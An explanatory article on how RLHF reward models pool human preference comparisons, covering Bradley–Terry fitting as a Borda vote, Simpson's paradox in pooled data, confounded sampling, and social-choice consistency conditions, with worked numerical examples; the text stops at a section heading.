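# When aligning AI to each community's preferences conflicts with aligning it to everyone's pooled preferences

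## What do reward models learn from many people's choices?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their knowledge by learning to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. A model that predicts text well doesn't necessarily give good answers, so developers train it further. Much of this training relies on human judgment. People compare answers, and the model is adjusted to favor the kind they prefer. This is one of the main methods of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

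The people who make the comparisons belong to communities (countries, age groups, religions, online forums), and communities often want different things. A developer can train a model to follow each community's preferences, or can pool everyone's judgments and train it to follow the preferences of the whole population. Much of the time, both approaches lead to the same answer. Following a single choice through the training process helps show why they sometimes don't.

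### From a comparison to a changed model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and its recipe became the template. The researchers started from GPT-3, a model trained on internet text, and first taught it to imitate demonstrations written by people. Then, for each of some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields thirty-six. About 40 contractors did the work, and most comparisons reflect one contractor's judgment. Where the researchers could check contractors against each other, the contractors agreed about 73% of the time.

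The next step turns the comparisons into a reward model, a function that gives each answer a score. Usually this is itself a language model, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Nobody ever reports a score directly. The fit infers scores from choices by way of the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

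$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A gap of 0 means a coin flip, a gap of 1 means that people pick A about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. To fit the scores, training minimises a loss averaged over all recorded comparisons:

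$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

If the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss on that comparison is 0.31, and if it scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. Fitting the model therefore moves the scores towards the gaps that best predict the recorded choices.

In the last step the reward model takes over from the people. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy, meaning the model's rule for how likely it is to give each answer to a prompt. Chasing the score alone would soon exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the objective includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

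$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the answers $y$ that policy $\pi$ gives to prompts $x$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that difference. If training reached the exact optimum, each answer's new probability would be proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\lambda}$.

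RLHF is now only one part of this later training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook revised as recently as November 2026, describes it alongside training models to imitate good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. AI systems also now make many of the comparisons that people once made. But preference training still governs style and judgments that are hard to write down, and according to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

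### Fitting one score is a way of holding a vote

The Bradley–Terry model makes sense if each answer has one true quality and people perceive it imperfectly. It makes less sense when people want different answers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like answers with careful caveats. The best-fitting score gap is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 in favour of directness. The gap would be the same if all the annotators were nearly indifferent and each picked the direct answer six times in ten, so it doesn't show whether annotators disagree with each other or are each unsure.

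The optimal policy depends on the drift penalty, $\lambda$. Suppose the starting model gives the two styles equally often. With $\lambda = 1$, the optimal policy is direct 60% of the time, matching the annotators' split. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it is direct about 98% of the time, so the 40% who preferred the other style rarely see it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that a small error or compromise in the scores can become a large one in the policy.

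When annotators disagree, the fitting procedure determines whose preference wins, which makes it a voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses social choice theory, the study of voting rules, to work out which rule RLHF applies. It treats the annotator's identity as hidden context, which affects the choice but is never given to the reward model. The rule is the Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers in the order of their Borda scores, provided that the model can assign each answer any reward and the data contain enough comparisons to determine how often each answer beats each other one.

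The proof is short. At the best fit, nudging any one answer's score up or down cannot reduce the loss, so the derivative with respect to that score is zero. Written out for answer $y$, that condition is

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big]$$

where $z$ is a randomly drawn rival. In words, the win rate that the model predicts for $y$, averaged over rivals, must equal its actual average win rate. The right-hand side rises whenever $r(y)$ rises. A higher Borda score therefore requires a higher fitted score, and the two orderings coincide. Halpern and colleagues trace the central identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, long before anyone had a language model to train.

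*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. A colour's Borda score is the number of pairwise comparisons it wins across all the ballots. Red beats green on all five ballots and blue on two, for a score of 7. Blue beats red on three and green on three, for a score of 6. Green beats blue on two and red on none, for a score of 2. Red has the highest score, even though three of the five people, a majority, rank blue first.

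Solving the Bradley–Terry fit for these ballots puts red 0.31 above blue and blue 1.24 above green. The predictions that follow from those scores are odd when set against the ballots:

| Comparison | Actual share preferring the first | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Every individual prediction is wrong, and the first has the wrong winner. Yet the averages match, as the theorem requires. Red wins 70% of its contests in both columns, blue 60% and green 20%. Red's unanimous win over green offsets its loss to blue in the average. Nobody ranks green first, but its presence changes the result, because blue beats red three to two if green drops out.

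Whether this is a defect depends on what one wants from a vote. Borda favors broadly acceptable options, and one could reasonably call red the better compromise because it is nobody's last choice, while blue is the last choice of two people. But nobody chose Borda for that reason; it came with a convenient loss function.

Ordinary engineering decisions can also change the winner. One is how often annotators see each answer, since the "randomly drawn rival" comes from the dataset. If red and blue appear equally often, red wins only when green makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers. Below that, the same five people produce a reward model that ranks blue first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this dependence on the sampled comparisons as a key limitation of RLHF. Preprocessing matters too. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments reduce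 the votes on each pair to a single majority verdict before fitting. This replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win, and blue wins under that rule.

Real training departs from the theorem in other ways. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists the differences from an election. Each annotator sees a tiny fraction of the possible answers, and the annotators may not resemble the population. The reward model must also score answers that no one has judged, as if an election had to rate candidates who had not yet entered, so it cannot set each answer's score independently. The Borda result is best read as describing what the standard method tends towards under ideal conditions.

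### The community target and the aggregate target

In the colour example, suppose the two red-lovers form one community and the three blue-lovers another. The *community target* is the answer or behaviour that a community's own preferences select, so it is red for the first community and blue for the second. Because the members of each community agree completely, the method of counting their votes doesn't change either target.

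The *aggregate target* is the answer or behaviour that a stated rule selects from the whole population's preferences. The words "a stated rule" carry most of the weight, since at least three rules have a fair claim to the job:

- The *majority winner* is the answer that beats every other answer in head-to-head majority votes. Social choice theorists call it the Condorcet winner. Here it is blue. Some populations have none, because majorities can run in a circle.
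- The *Borda winner* is the answer with the best average record against its rivals, and it is what an idealised reward model ranks first. Here it is red.
- The *welfare winner* is the answer with the highest average utility, where utility measures how much good an answer does each person. Here the ballots do not settle it.

The same rankings can leave either color with the higher average utility. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1. The two people who prefer red give red 1 and blue 0, and the other three give blue 1. If those three give red 0.9, red averages 0.94 and blue averages 0.60. If they give red 0.1 instead, red averages 0.46 and blue wins.

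When there are only two answers, majority and Borda must agree, but welfare can still favour the other answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the users are well off and would rather read about something else, so leaving the grant out wins under both majority and Borda. If including the information lowers each well-off user's utility by 0.05 and raises each low-income student's by 0.9, it raises average utility by 0.14. The answer that mentions the grant is then both the welfare winner and the low-income students' community target, but a reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons would still rank it below the other answer.

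"Aligned with aggregate human preferences" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the rule for combining them. Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions all at once, and Gârbacea draws on it to conclude that no way of merging differing preferences is value-neutral. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem does not carry over directly to RLHF, but the colour ballots support the same conclusion without it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) raises the earlier questions of which people give feedback and what form it takes.

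In InstructGPT's data, "the whole population" was about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who followed OpenAI's written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues said they were not claiming this was the right group, and added that no system could align with everyone's preferences at once.

An alignment target can also include more than one answer. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes models that present the range of reasonable views, models that users can steer towards a chosen perspective, and models that give each answer as often as a given population would. Whether a model of the last kind counts as aligned depends on which population it is compared with. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) constructs an example with two equally large groups, one choosing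 option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' probabilities still matches the overall 50–50 split, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

### What counts as a community

A community here is any set of people whose preferences someone tallies together, such as people of one nationality, people of a similar age or members of a forum. The definition is broad because researchers draw the lines in very different places. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) uses 6,919 communities on the discussion site Reddit and estimates their preferences from upvotes. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) allows any list of groups fixed in advance, including overlapping ones, so one person can be a nurse, a Catholic and a Brazilian at once. Overlap complicates matters because that person belongs to three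 communities but receives one answer. Treating every combination of memberships as its own community removes the overlap, but ten groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations, most of them with very little data.

Lin and Wei present community-level alignment as a "middle ground" between global and individual alignment. Global alignment applies one standard to everybody and tends to override minority norms. Individual alignment, which Gârbacea defends, fits the model to each user and so avoids pooling preferences at all. But most users provide little evidence of what they want, and a separate model for each is expensive. Pooling preferences by community provides enough data to learn from while preserving some of the differences between people.

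The argument assumes that members of a community mostly agree, but the evidence from *CommunityBench* is mixed. Its questions offer about four options each, and the average spread of opinion within a community is 1.54 on a scale where four equally popular options would score 2. That is a lot of disagreement, though the options were chosen to contrast and upvotes measure preference only roughly. When a community disagrees internally, its target depends on the rule for combining members' preferences, just as the whole population's does. Dividing communities into smaller groups helps only up to a point, since small groups give unreliable estimates, as Wu and Bodhwani caution.

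### Four ways the targets come apart

A community target and an aggregate target may conflict because of *uneven sampling*. If communities judge different prompts or answers in different proportions, merging their data can reverse a preference they all share, which is known as Simpson's paradox. The cause may also be *the rule or the reward model*. Even with balanced sampling, some voting rules can overturn an agreement between communities, and so can some reward models that are too rigid to score each answer freely. Another possible cause is *real disagreement*, where communities want different answers and no single answer can be every community's first choice. Finally, the cause may be *missing intensity*. A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much they care, so pooled choices can favour an answer that does less good on average. Theorists measure this loss as distortion.

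## Can every community prefer one answer while the pooled data favour another?

Yes, this can happen through Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that comes out the same way in every group reverses or disappears when the groups are combined. Edward H. Simpson described it in 1951. *Simpson's Paradox* (Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay, 2021) cites an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. At one point, a larger share of recorded cases had died in Italy than in China, although the share was lower in Italy within every age group. The people infected in Italy tended to be older, and the disease killed older people more often in both countries.

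In preference data, communities take the place of age groups. What matters is exposure, meaning how often each community judges each answer.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has two candidate answers to a prompt, A and B. Annotators in two communities compare each candidate with a baseline answer, C, and nobody compares A with B directly. Most of the comparisons between B and C come from community 1, and most of those between A and C come from community 2.

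| | A beats C | B beats C |
|---|---|---|
| Community 1 | 90 of 100 (90%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| Community 2 | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Pooled | 390 of 1,100 (35%) | 820 of 1,100 (75%) |

Against C, A does 10 points better than B in each community but 39 points worse in the pooled data. This happens because most of B's comparisons with C come from community 1, which dislikes C and picks almost anything over it, while most of A's come from community 2, which likes C.

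A reward model fitted to the pool inherits the mistake. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a lemma that makes the scores easy to compute. If an answer has met only one rival, and each has beaten the other at least once, the best-fitting score gap is the one that reproduces the observed win share exactly. In the Bradley–Terry model, that gap is the logarithm of wins divided by losses. With C's score set to 0:

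| Data used for the fit | Score of A | Score of B | Predicted share preferring A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community 1 alone | 2.20 | 1.39 | 69% |
| Community 2 alone | −0.85 | −1.39 | 63% |
| Pooled, as collected | −0.60 | 1.07 | 16% |
| Pooled, with equal exposure | 0.41 | 0.00 | 60% |

B's pooled score is 1.67 higher than A's. If the starting model is equally likely to give A or B and the drift penalty is light ($\lambda = 0.1$), the optimal policy gives B more than 18 million times as often as A.

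A developer who checked only how well the reward model predicted the pooled data would find nothing to fix, because its predictions match both pooled percentages perfectly. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that a perfect match is possible exactly when the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. This dataset has no loops, since nobody compared A with B, so the model could have matched any percentages.

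Without a direct comparison of A and B, each community's preference for A is an inference from the Bradley–Terry model, and it could be wrong. For example, 80% of community 1 might rank B first, A second and C last, another 10% might rank A first, C second and B last, and the rest might rank C first. Those rankings would produce the 90% and 80% in the table, yet at least 80% of the community would choose B over A. Comparing every candidate with a baseline takes fewer pairings (10 instead of 45 for ten candidates), but it assumes that scores against the baseline also predict how the candidates compare with each other. The rest of the example makes that assumption.

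The counts are invented, and whether real preference datasets contain reversals like this one is an empirical question.

### Reweighting to equal exposure

The reversal disappears if each community has the same influence on A's record as on B's. Averaging the two communities equally gives A 60% and B 50%. In practice, a developer would weight the individual comparisons. Each comparison counts 5.5 times where a community made 100 and 0.55 times where it made 1,000, so every community contributes the equivalent of 550 comparisons to each answer's record.

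A leads by 10 points however the communities are weighted, as long as the weights are the same for both answers, because it leads by 10 points in each community. For example, if community 1 makes up 90% of the population and the weights reflect that, A gets 84% and B gets 74%.

It doesn't take much unevenness to undo that lead. Let $a$ be the fraction of A's comparisons that come from community 1, and $b$ the fraction of B's. The pooled shares are then

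$$\text{A: } 0.3 + 0.6a \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.2 + 0.6b$$

and B comes out ahead whenever $b$ exceeds $a$ by more than one sixth. If community 1 supplies half of A's comparisons and 70% of B's, the data already point the wrong way. The danger is greatest when communities differ a lot in how they see the baseline and only a little in how they rate A against B.

Reweighting requires community labels, which pooled datasets often lack. It also adds noise, because 100 judgments now count as 550. By a standard approximation, the 1,100 reweighted comparisons for each answer carry about as much information as 364 equally weighted ones. If one community never judged an answer, reweighting cannot fill the gap, and the developer must collect new comparisons or guess.

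### When a reversal is impossible

Suppose every community compares A directly with B, on the same prompt. Community $g$ makes $n_g$ comparisons and prefers A in a share $p_g$ of them. The pooled share preferring A is

$$p = \frac{\sum_g n_g\,p_g}{\sum_g n_g} = \sum_g w_g\,p_g, \qquad w_g = \frac{n_g}{\sum_h n_h}$$

The weights $w_g$ are never negative and add up to 1, so $p$ is a weighted average and must lie between the lowest and highest community shares. If every $p_g$ is above one half, so is $p$. This holds even if one community supplies 99% of the data. In the example, if the communities chose A over B at the predicted rates of 69% and 63%, the pooled share would fall between 63% and 69% regardless of the counts.

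The same reasoning covers indirect comparisons if A and B are each compared with the same rival and each community's weight $w_g$ is the same in both comparisons. A's pooled lead is then $\sum_g w_g\,(p_g^A - p_g^B)$, a weighted average of its leads in the communities, where $p_g^A$ and $p_g^B$ are the two answers' win shares against the rival. If every lead is positive, so is the average. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) connects this to the sure-thing principle, the idea that whatever helps in every case must help on average. The principle holds when both averages use the same mixture of cases. Simpson's paradox feels impossible because people apply the principle when the two averages use different mixtures.

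Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay prove several conditions that a reversal between two groups must meet. In preference data, A's win share must differ between the two communities, and so must B's. At least one community must also have judged A and B different numbers of times. A developer can check this last condition by counting judgments before fitting a model.

Overrepresenting one community does not by itself reverse a head-to-head preference that every community shares. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes a simulation with two parties and three answers in which the second party supplies twice as many comparisons as the first, and each party spreads its comparisons evenly over the three pairs. Pooling picks an answer other than the population's Condorcet winner. But the second party has the same two-thirds weight on every pair, so the imbalance can change the pooled preference only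 on pairs where the parties disagree.

The guarantee for direct comparisons covers only the recorded share for one pair, while a reward model fits all the pairs at once. If each community adds 100 direct comparisons of A with B to the original 2,200 comparisons, A wins 132 of the 200 new ones, or 66%. The refitted model still puts B ahead by 1.02, because the uneven comparisons with C outnumber the direct ones eleven to one. A and B have the same number of comparisons against each opponent, so the fit ranks them by total wins, and A doesn't overtake B until there are about 1,300 direct comparisons.

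### What has to be uneven

The example varied only how many comparisons each community made for each pair. Differences in the alternatives each answer is compared with, or in the prompts, can also make the pooled data reverse a preference that every community shares.

A reward model is supposed to allow for the strength of an answer's rivals, much as a chess rating allows for the strength of a player's opponents. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines when it succeeds. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry fit weights its errors on each pair by how often that pair appears in the data. If some set of scores reproduces every recorded choice rate, the fit recovers those rates and the weights don't matter. If none does, the fit is a compromise, and the pairs that appear most often influence it most.

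Merging communities tends to create the second situation, even when a Bradley–Terry model describes each community perfectly. In the worked example with equal exposure, the pooled scores predict that 60% of people prefer A to B, but the average of the two communities' own rates is 66%. The figures differ because merging communities averages their preference probabilities but not the score gaps between answers.

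Because of that mismatch, different rivals can produce a reversal even if both communities make exactly the same number of comparisons for every pair. Suppose A meets only C, B meets only D, and comparisons of C with D link the two:

| | A beats C | C beats D | D beats B | Implied share preferring A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community 1 | 99% | 10% | 10% | 55% |
| Community 2 | 10% | 99% | 10% | 55% |
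| Pooled | 54.5% | 54.5% | 10% | 14% |

Multiplying the odds along a row gives the odds of preferring A to B. In each community, one near-unanimous result, with odds of 99 to 1, narrowly outweighs two lopsided losses. The communities disagree about which result that is, so pooling shrinks both results to odds of about 1.2 to 1. They agree that D loses to B, which pooling leaves unchanged, so the pooled data favour B. Comparing A and B with the same rivals, or with each other, would help, but reweighting can't because exposure is already equal.

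Leaving a pair of answers out of the dataset can have similar effects. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates this with three kinds of annotator whose majority preferences run in a circle: X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. If the three kinds are equally common and the data cover all three pairs equally, the scores tie. Without the X–Z comparisons, X gets the highest score; without X–Y, Y does; and without Y–Z, Z does. Because the annotators disagree with one another, the omission changes the winner but doesn't reverse a preference they all share.

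Much of the theory sets such problems aside. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, for instance, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) draw every annotator's pairs from the same distribution, so the same mix of people judges each answer. Noothigattu and colleagues are more cautious. They call fitting one model to many people's comparisons a "leap of faith", and they guarantee that the fit respects a shared preference for A over B only if A beats B more often than it loses to B and, against every other answer, has more wins and fewer losses than B does. In the worked example, A has 390 wins against C and B has 820, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Even with equal exposure, a reward model restricted to a fixed set of features can override a unanimous preference, as Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*.

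### When people write the prompts they judge

An assignment schedule could keep exposure even, but much preference data is collected without one. A user types a question, the system shows two answers, and the user picks one. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) use causal inference to analyse this arrangement, as researchers do to judge whether a drug works when doctors didn't assign it at random. The prompt and the two answers are the treatment, and the user's choice is the outcome.

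Recorded choices show what people in general would choose only under *unconfoundedness*, which means that what a person would prefer is unrelated to what that person happened to see. Self-written prompts break this condition. In one of the paper's examples, medical experts ask about niche topics and like the jargon-filled answers they receive. Laypeople rarely ask such questions, so they rarely get to reject such answers. A reward model trained on the pooled data learns to favour technical answers and has no way to detect that the choices came almost entirely from experts.

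An analyst who knows who the experts are can remove the confounding by examining each group separately, but only if there is *overlap*, meaning that each group has some chance of judging each kind of text. This condition is hard to meet with language because nearly every prompt is unique. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore ask for overlap in the features that drive preferences, such as topic, tone and completeness, rather than in the exact wording.

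They tested how much overlap matters using HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons in which some labellers judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The helpfulness labellers saw ordinary requests, while the harmlessness labellers saw attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added synthetic labels showing which answer each kind of labeller would have chosen on the other kind's prompts. With both sets of labels, the experimenters could control the amount of confounding through a parameter $\rho$, the probability that a prompt's type matches the labeller's objective. At $\rho = 1$, labellers see only their own type of prompt, as in the original data. At $\rho = 0.5$, prompt type is random.

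Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, with $\rho$ running from 0.5 to 1, and trained three reward models on each. All three models received the labeller's objective as an input.

- The *base* model adds the objective to its representation of the text and outputs a score.
- The *multihead* model computes one shared representation of the text and passes it to a separate scoring layer for each objective.
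- The *adversarial* model adds to the multihead design a second network that tries to guess the objective from the shared representation. Training rewards the representation for defeating the guesser, which pushes it to discard clues about prompt type.

The important test is predicting choices in mismatched cases, such as which response a labeller concerned with helpfulness would choose on a prompt written to provoke harm. Random guessing would score 50%.

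| $\rho$ in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

With no overlap, every design scores just below 55%, and the adversarial model does worst. On matched cases it scores 68.4%, so a developer who tested only on data like the training set would think it was the best of the three. Once there is some overlap, adversarial training beats the multihead design by 2.6 to 2.7 points at $\rho = 0.9$ and $0.8$. A little overlap improves scores more than the choice of architecture does. Lowering $\rho$ from $1$ to $0.9$, so that one training comparison in ten is mismatched, raises the adversarial model's score by 5.4 points, more than half the gain from full randomisation.

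The experiment is relevant to the remedy, although it doesn't produce a reversal between two answers. Its models were given each labeller's group and still failed, so adding community labels isn't enough to fix confounded data. The setting was easier than real life in one way, since actual users don't state their objectives, and harder in another, since few datasets have no overlap at all. The mismatched labels were synthetic, so the accuracy figures are best read as comparisons between conditions.

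Narrow sampling reduces accuracy even when everyone has the same preferences. In another experiment in the same paper, one fixed rule decided every comparison, weighting truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. When the two qualities were strongly correlated in the training data (0.9), accuracy fell from 67.6% on similar test data to 57.8% on pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. With uncorrelated training data, it fell only from 69.3% to 64.5%. The model trained on correlated data had seen too few cases in which the two qualities conflicted to learn how to trade them off.

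Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that the better fix is to change how developers collect data. They recommend randomly assigning prompts and answers across a representative group of people and asking them for their reasons as well as their choices.

### Which table to believe

So far the community rows have been right and the pooled row wrong. That isn't a general rule, and the numbers alone can't settle it. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay discuss a pair of examples by the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick, who attached two stories to a single table:

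| | Treated patients, or white plants | Untreated patients, or black plants |
|---|---|---|
| Men, or tall plants | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women, or short plants | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone, or all plants | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

In the medical story, the percentages are recovery rates. Treated patients recover less often than untreated ones among both men and women. The treatment looks good overall only because doctors gave it mostly to men, who recover more often anyway, so a doctor should use the split table and withhold the treatment. In the farming story, the percentages are plants with a high yield. Black plants do better than white ones among both tall and short plants, but the white variety mostly grows tall, and tall plants yield more. A farmer choosing seed doesn't know how tall each plant will be, and so should use the pooled table and plant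 white.

The stories differ in the direction of cause and effect. Sex influenced who got the treatment, whereas variety influences height. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised this distinction in a test called the back-door criterion. Roughly, the analyst should split the data by a factor that affects both the choice and the outcome, but not by one that the choice itself brings about. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay accept that causal knowledge helps in deciding what to do, but they object to treating it as a complete solution. The causal diagram has to come from somewhere other than the table, and some examples, such as coloured chips in hats, have no natural causal story. They also prove that a reversal can appear, vanish and reappear endlessly as counts accumulate, so waiting for more data may not help.

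In the worked example, too, the right table depends on how the communities were formed. If they are two countries, the annotators' nationality was fixed before they saw any answer, and it affected both which answer they judged and how they felt about C. The split table is then right, and A is the better answer for both countries. Suppose instead that the developer showed A or B to 2,200 people at random, then applied the label "community 1" to those who stayed for a long conversation. Of the 1,100 people shown each answer, 1,000 stayed with B and 100 with A. The communities are now partly a result of the answers, so splitting by them hides B's main advantage. In this version, more people do prefer B to the baseline, 75% against 35% for A.

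Nationality and age clearly belong with the first version. Online forums are harder to place because people join and leave them partly in response to what they read there.

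## If two communities choose the same answer, must their union choose it too?

Pooling can overturn a shared choice even without uneven exposure. Suppose everyone in two communities ranks every answer, and both communities choose the same one. With some voting rules, merging the ballots and counting them again under the same rule can still produce a different winner.

Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, picture two committees that meet separately and reach the same decision. If they then met together, they should reach it again. To state this exactly, write $f(X)$ for the set of winners that a rule $f$ returns for community $X$. The set has several members if there is a tie. *Population-consistency* requires that any answer that wins in both communities also wins in their union:

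$$f(X) \cap f(Y) \subseteq f(X \cup Y)$$

*Reinforcement* is stronger than population-consistency. If the communities share at least one winner, the union's winners must be exactly the shared ones, so $\subseteq$ becomes $=$. The two conditions differ only when there are ties. If X elects only a and Y has a tie between a and b, reinforcement makes a the union's only winner, while population-consistency would also allow b to win. Several theorists arrived at the idea of reinforcement independently, including John Smith (1973) and Peyton Young (1974).

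Scoring rules satisfy both conditions. In a scoring rule, each voter gives a fixed number of points to their first choice, second choice and so on, and the points are added up. With three answers, for example, the Borda rule gives 2, 1 and 0 points. An answer's total in the union is the sum of its totals in the two communities, so if no rival outscores it in either community, none does in the union. A rival that ties with it in one community but scores lower in the other also scores lower in the union.

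Young (1975) proved the converse. If a rule satisfies reinforcement, treats all voters alike and all answers alike, and lets tiny groups do no more than break ties, then it is a scoring rule. An idealised reward model ranks answers by Borda score, so it preserves a shared first choice when two communities are pooled, as long as both judge the same answers in the same proportions.

### Nine voters and a Condorcet winner

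Many people prefer a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, the answer that beats every other answer head to head, when there is one. No such rule can be population-consistent if it returns a definite set of winners, as an example with nine voters shows.

In community X, two voters rank a first, c second and b last (a>c>b), and one ranks c>b>a. In community Y, two voters rank a>b>c, two rank b>c>a, and two rank c>a>b. The table gives each majority margin, with the vote counts in brackets.

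| | a over b | a over c | c over b | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community X | +1 (2–1) | +1 (2–1) | +3 (3–0) | a beats both |
| Community Y | +2 (4–2) | −2 (2–4) | −2 (2–4) | a cycle |
| Union | +3 (6–3) | −1 (4–5) | +1 (5–4) | c beats both |

Community Y has a Condorcet cycle: a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, all by the same margin. No answer has an advantage over the others, so an even-handed rule declares a three-way tie. Answer a wins in X and ties for first in Y, but the rule must elect c alone in the union.

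Breaking the tie in Y doesn't help. If the rule picks b there, replace X with two voters who rank b>a>c and one who ranks a>c>b. Now b wins in both communities, but a wins in the union. If the rule picks c, another relabelling produces the same conflict. So whatever the rule returns for Y, some other community gets the same result while the union of the two gets a different one.

Young and Levenglick proved the original theorem. In *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024), Brandt, Dong and Peters give almost the same nine-voter proof and use a computer search to show that nine voters is the minimum for population-consistency with three candidates. For reinforcement, the minimum is eight voters, or five if the rule must treat all voters alike and all candidates alike.

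This conflict can arise only when at least one community has no Condorcet winner. If a were the Condorcet winner in both communities, its margins would add up and it would win in the union too. The majorities in X and Y also disagree when a and c are compared directly, since four of the six people in Y prefer c. Pooling the communities therefore changes the choice that the rule made in both, but it doesn't reverse a majority preference that they share.

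Borda handles the same ballots consistently. In X, a and c tie with 4 points each and b has 1. In Y, all three have 6. The union's totals are 10 each for a and c and 7 for b, so a and c tie again, as reinforcement requires. Borda's drawback is clearer in the version that Brandt and colleagues use, where the last voter in X ranks c>a>b. Borda then elects a in X by 5 points to 4 and in the union by 11 to 10, although c still beats both rivals head to head in the union.

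This affects reward models fitted to majority verdicts, which follow the Copeland rule and so always rank a Condorcet winner first. Such a model would rank answer a first on X's data, tie all three answers on Y's, and rank c first on the merged data. A model fitted to the individual votes would tie a and c for first on both X's data and the merged data.

Rules that return a complete ranking can avoid this problem. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes, and Young and Levenglick prove that it is essentially the only rule that respects Condorcet's principle, treats all alternatives alike and preserves any *ranking* on which two electorates agree. The example is consistent with this result because two communities can share a winner without sharing a ranking. Kemeny's rule gives a>c>b for X and a tie among a>b>c, b>c>a and c>a>b for Y. The two communities share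 a possible first choice but no ranking, so the union can adopt c>a>b. A reward model also produces a ranking, but with a light drift penalty the policy mostly uses the top of it, and Kemeny's rule doesn't guarantee that the union keeps a shared first choice.

Real ballots can produce similar failures. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (McCune and Wilson, 2025) studies elections that repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the fewest first choices. Cathy Giessel won a 2022 Alaska state senate race this way, beating Roger Holland 7,883 to 5,953 in the final round. But when McCune and Wilson divide the 16,709 ballots into groups of 1,614 and 15,095, Holland wins in both. The division is contrived, with only six votes separating the three candidates' first-choice totals in the larger group. McCune and Wilson looked for any division that would produce the paradox, so the example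 shows that it can occur with real preferences, but not how often it occurs in natural communities.

### Letting the rule return probabilities

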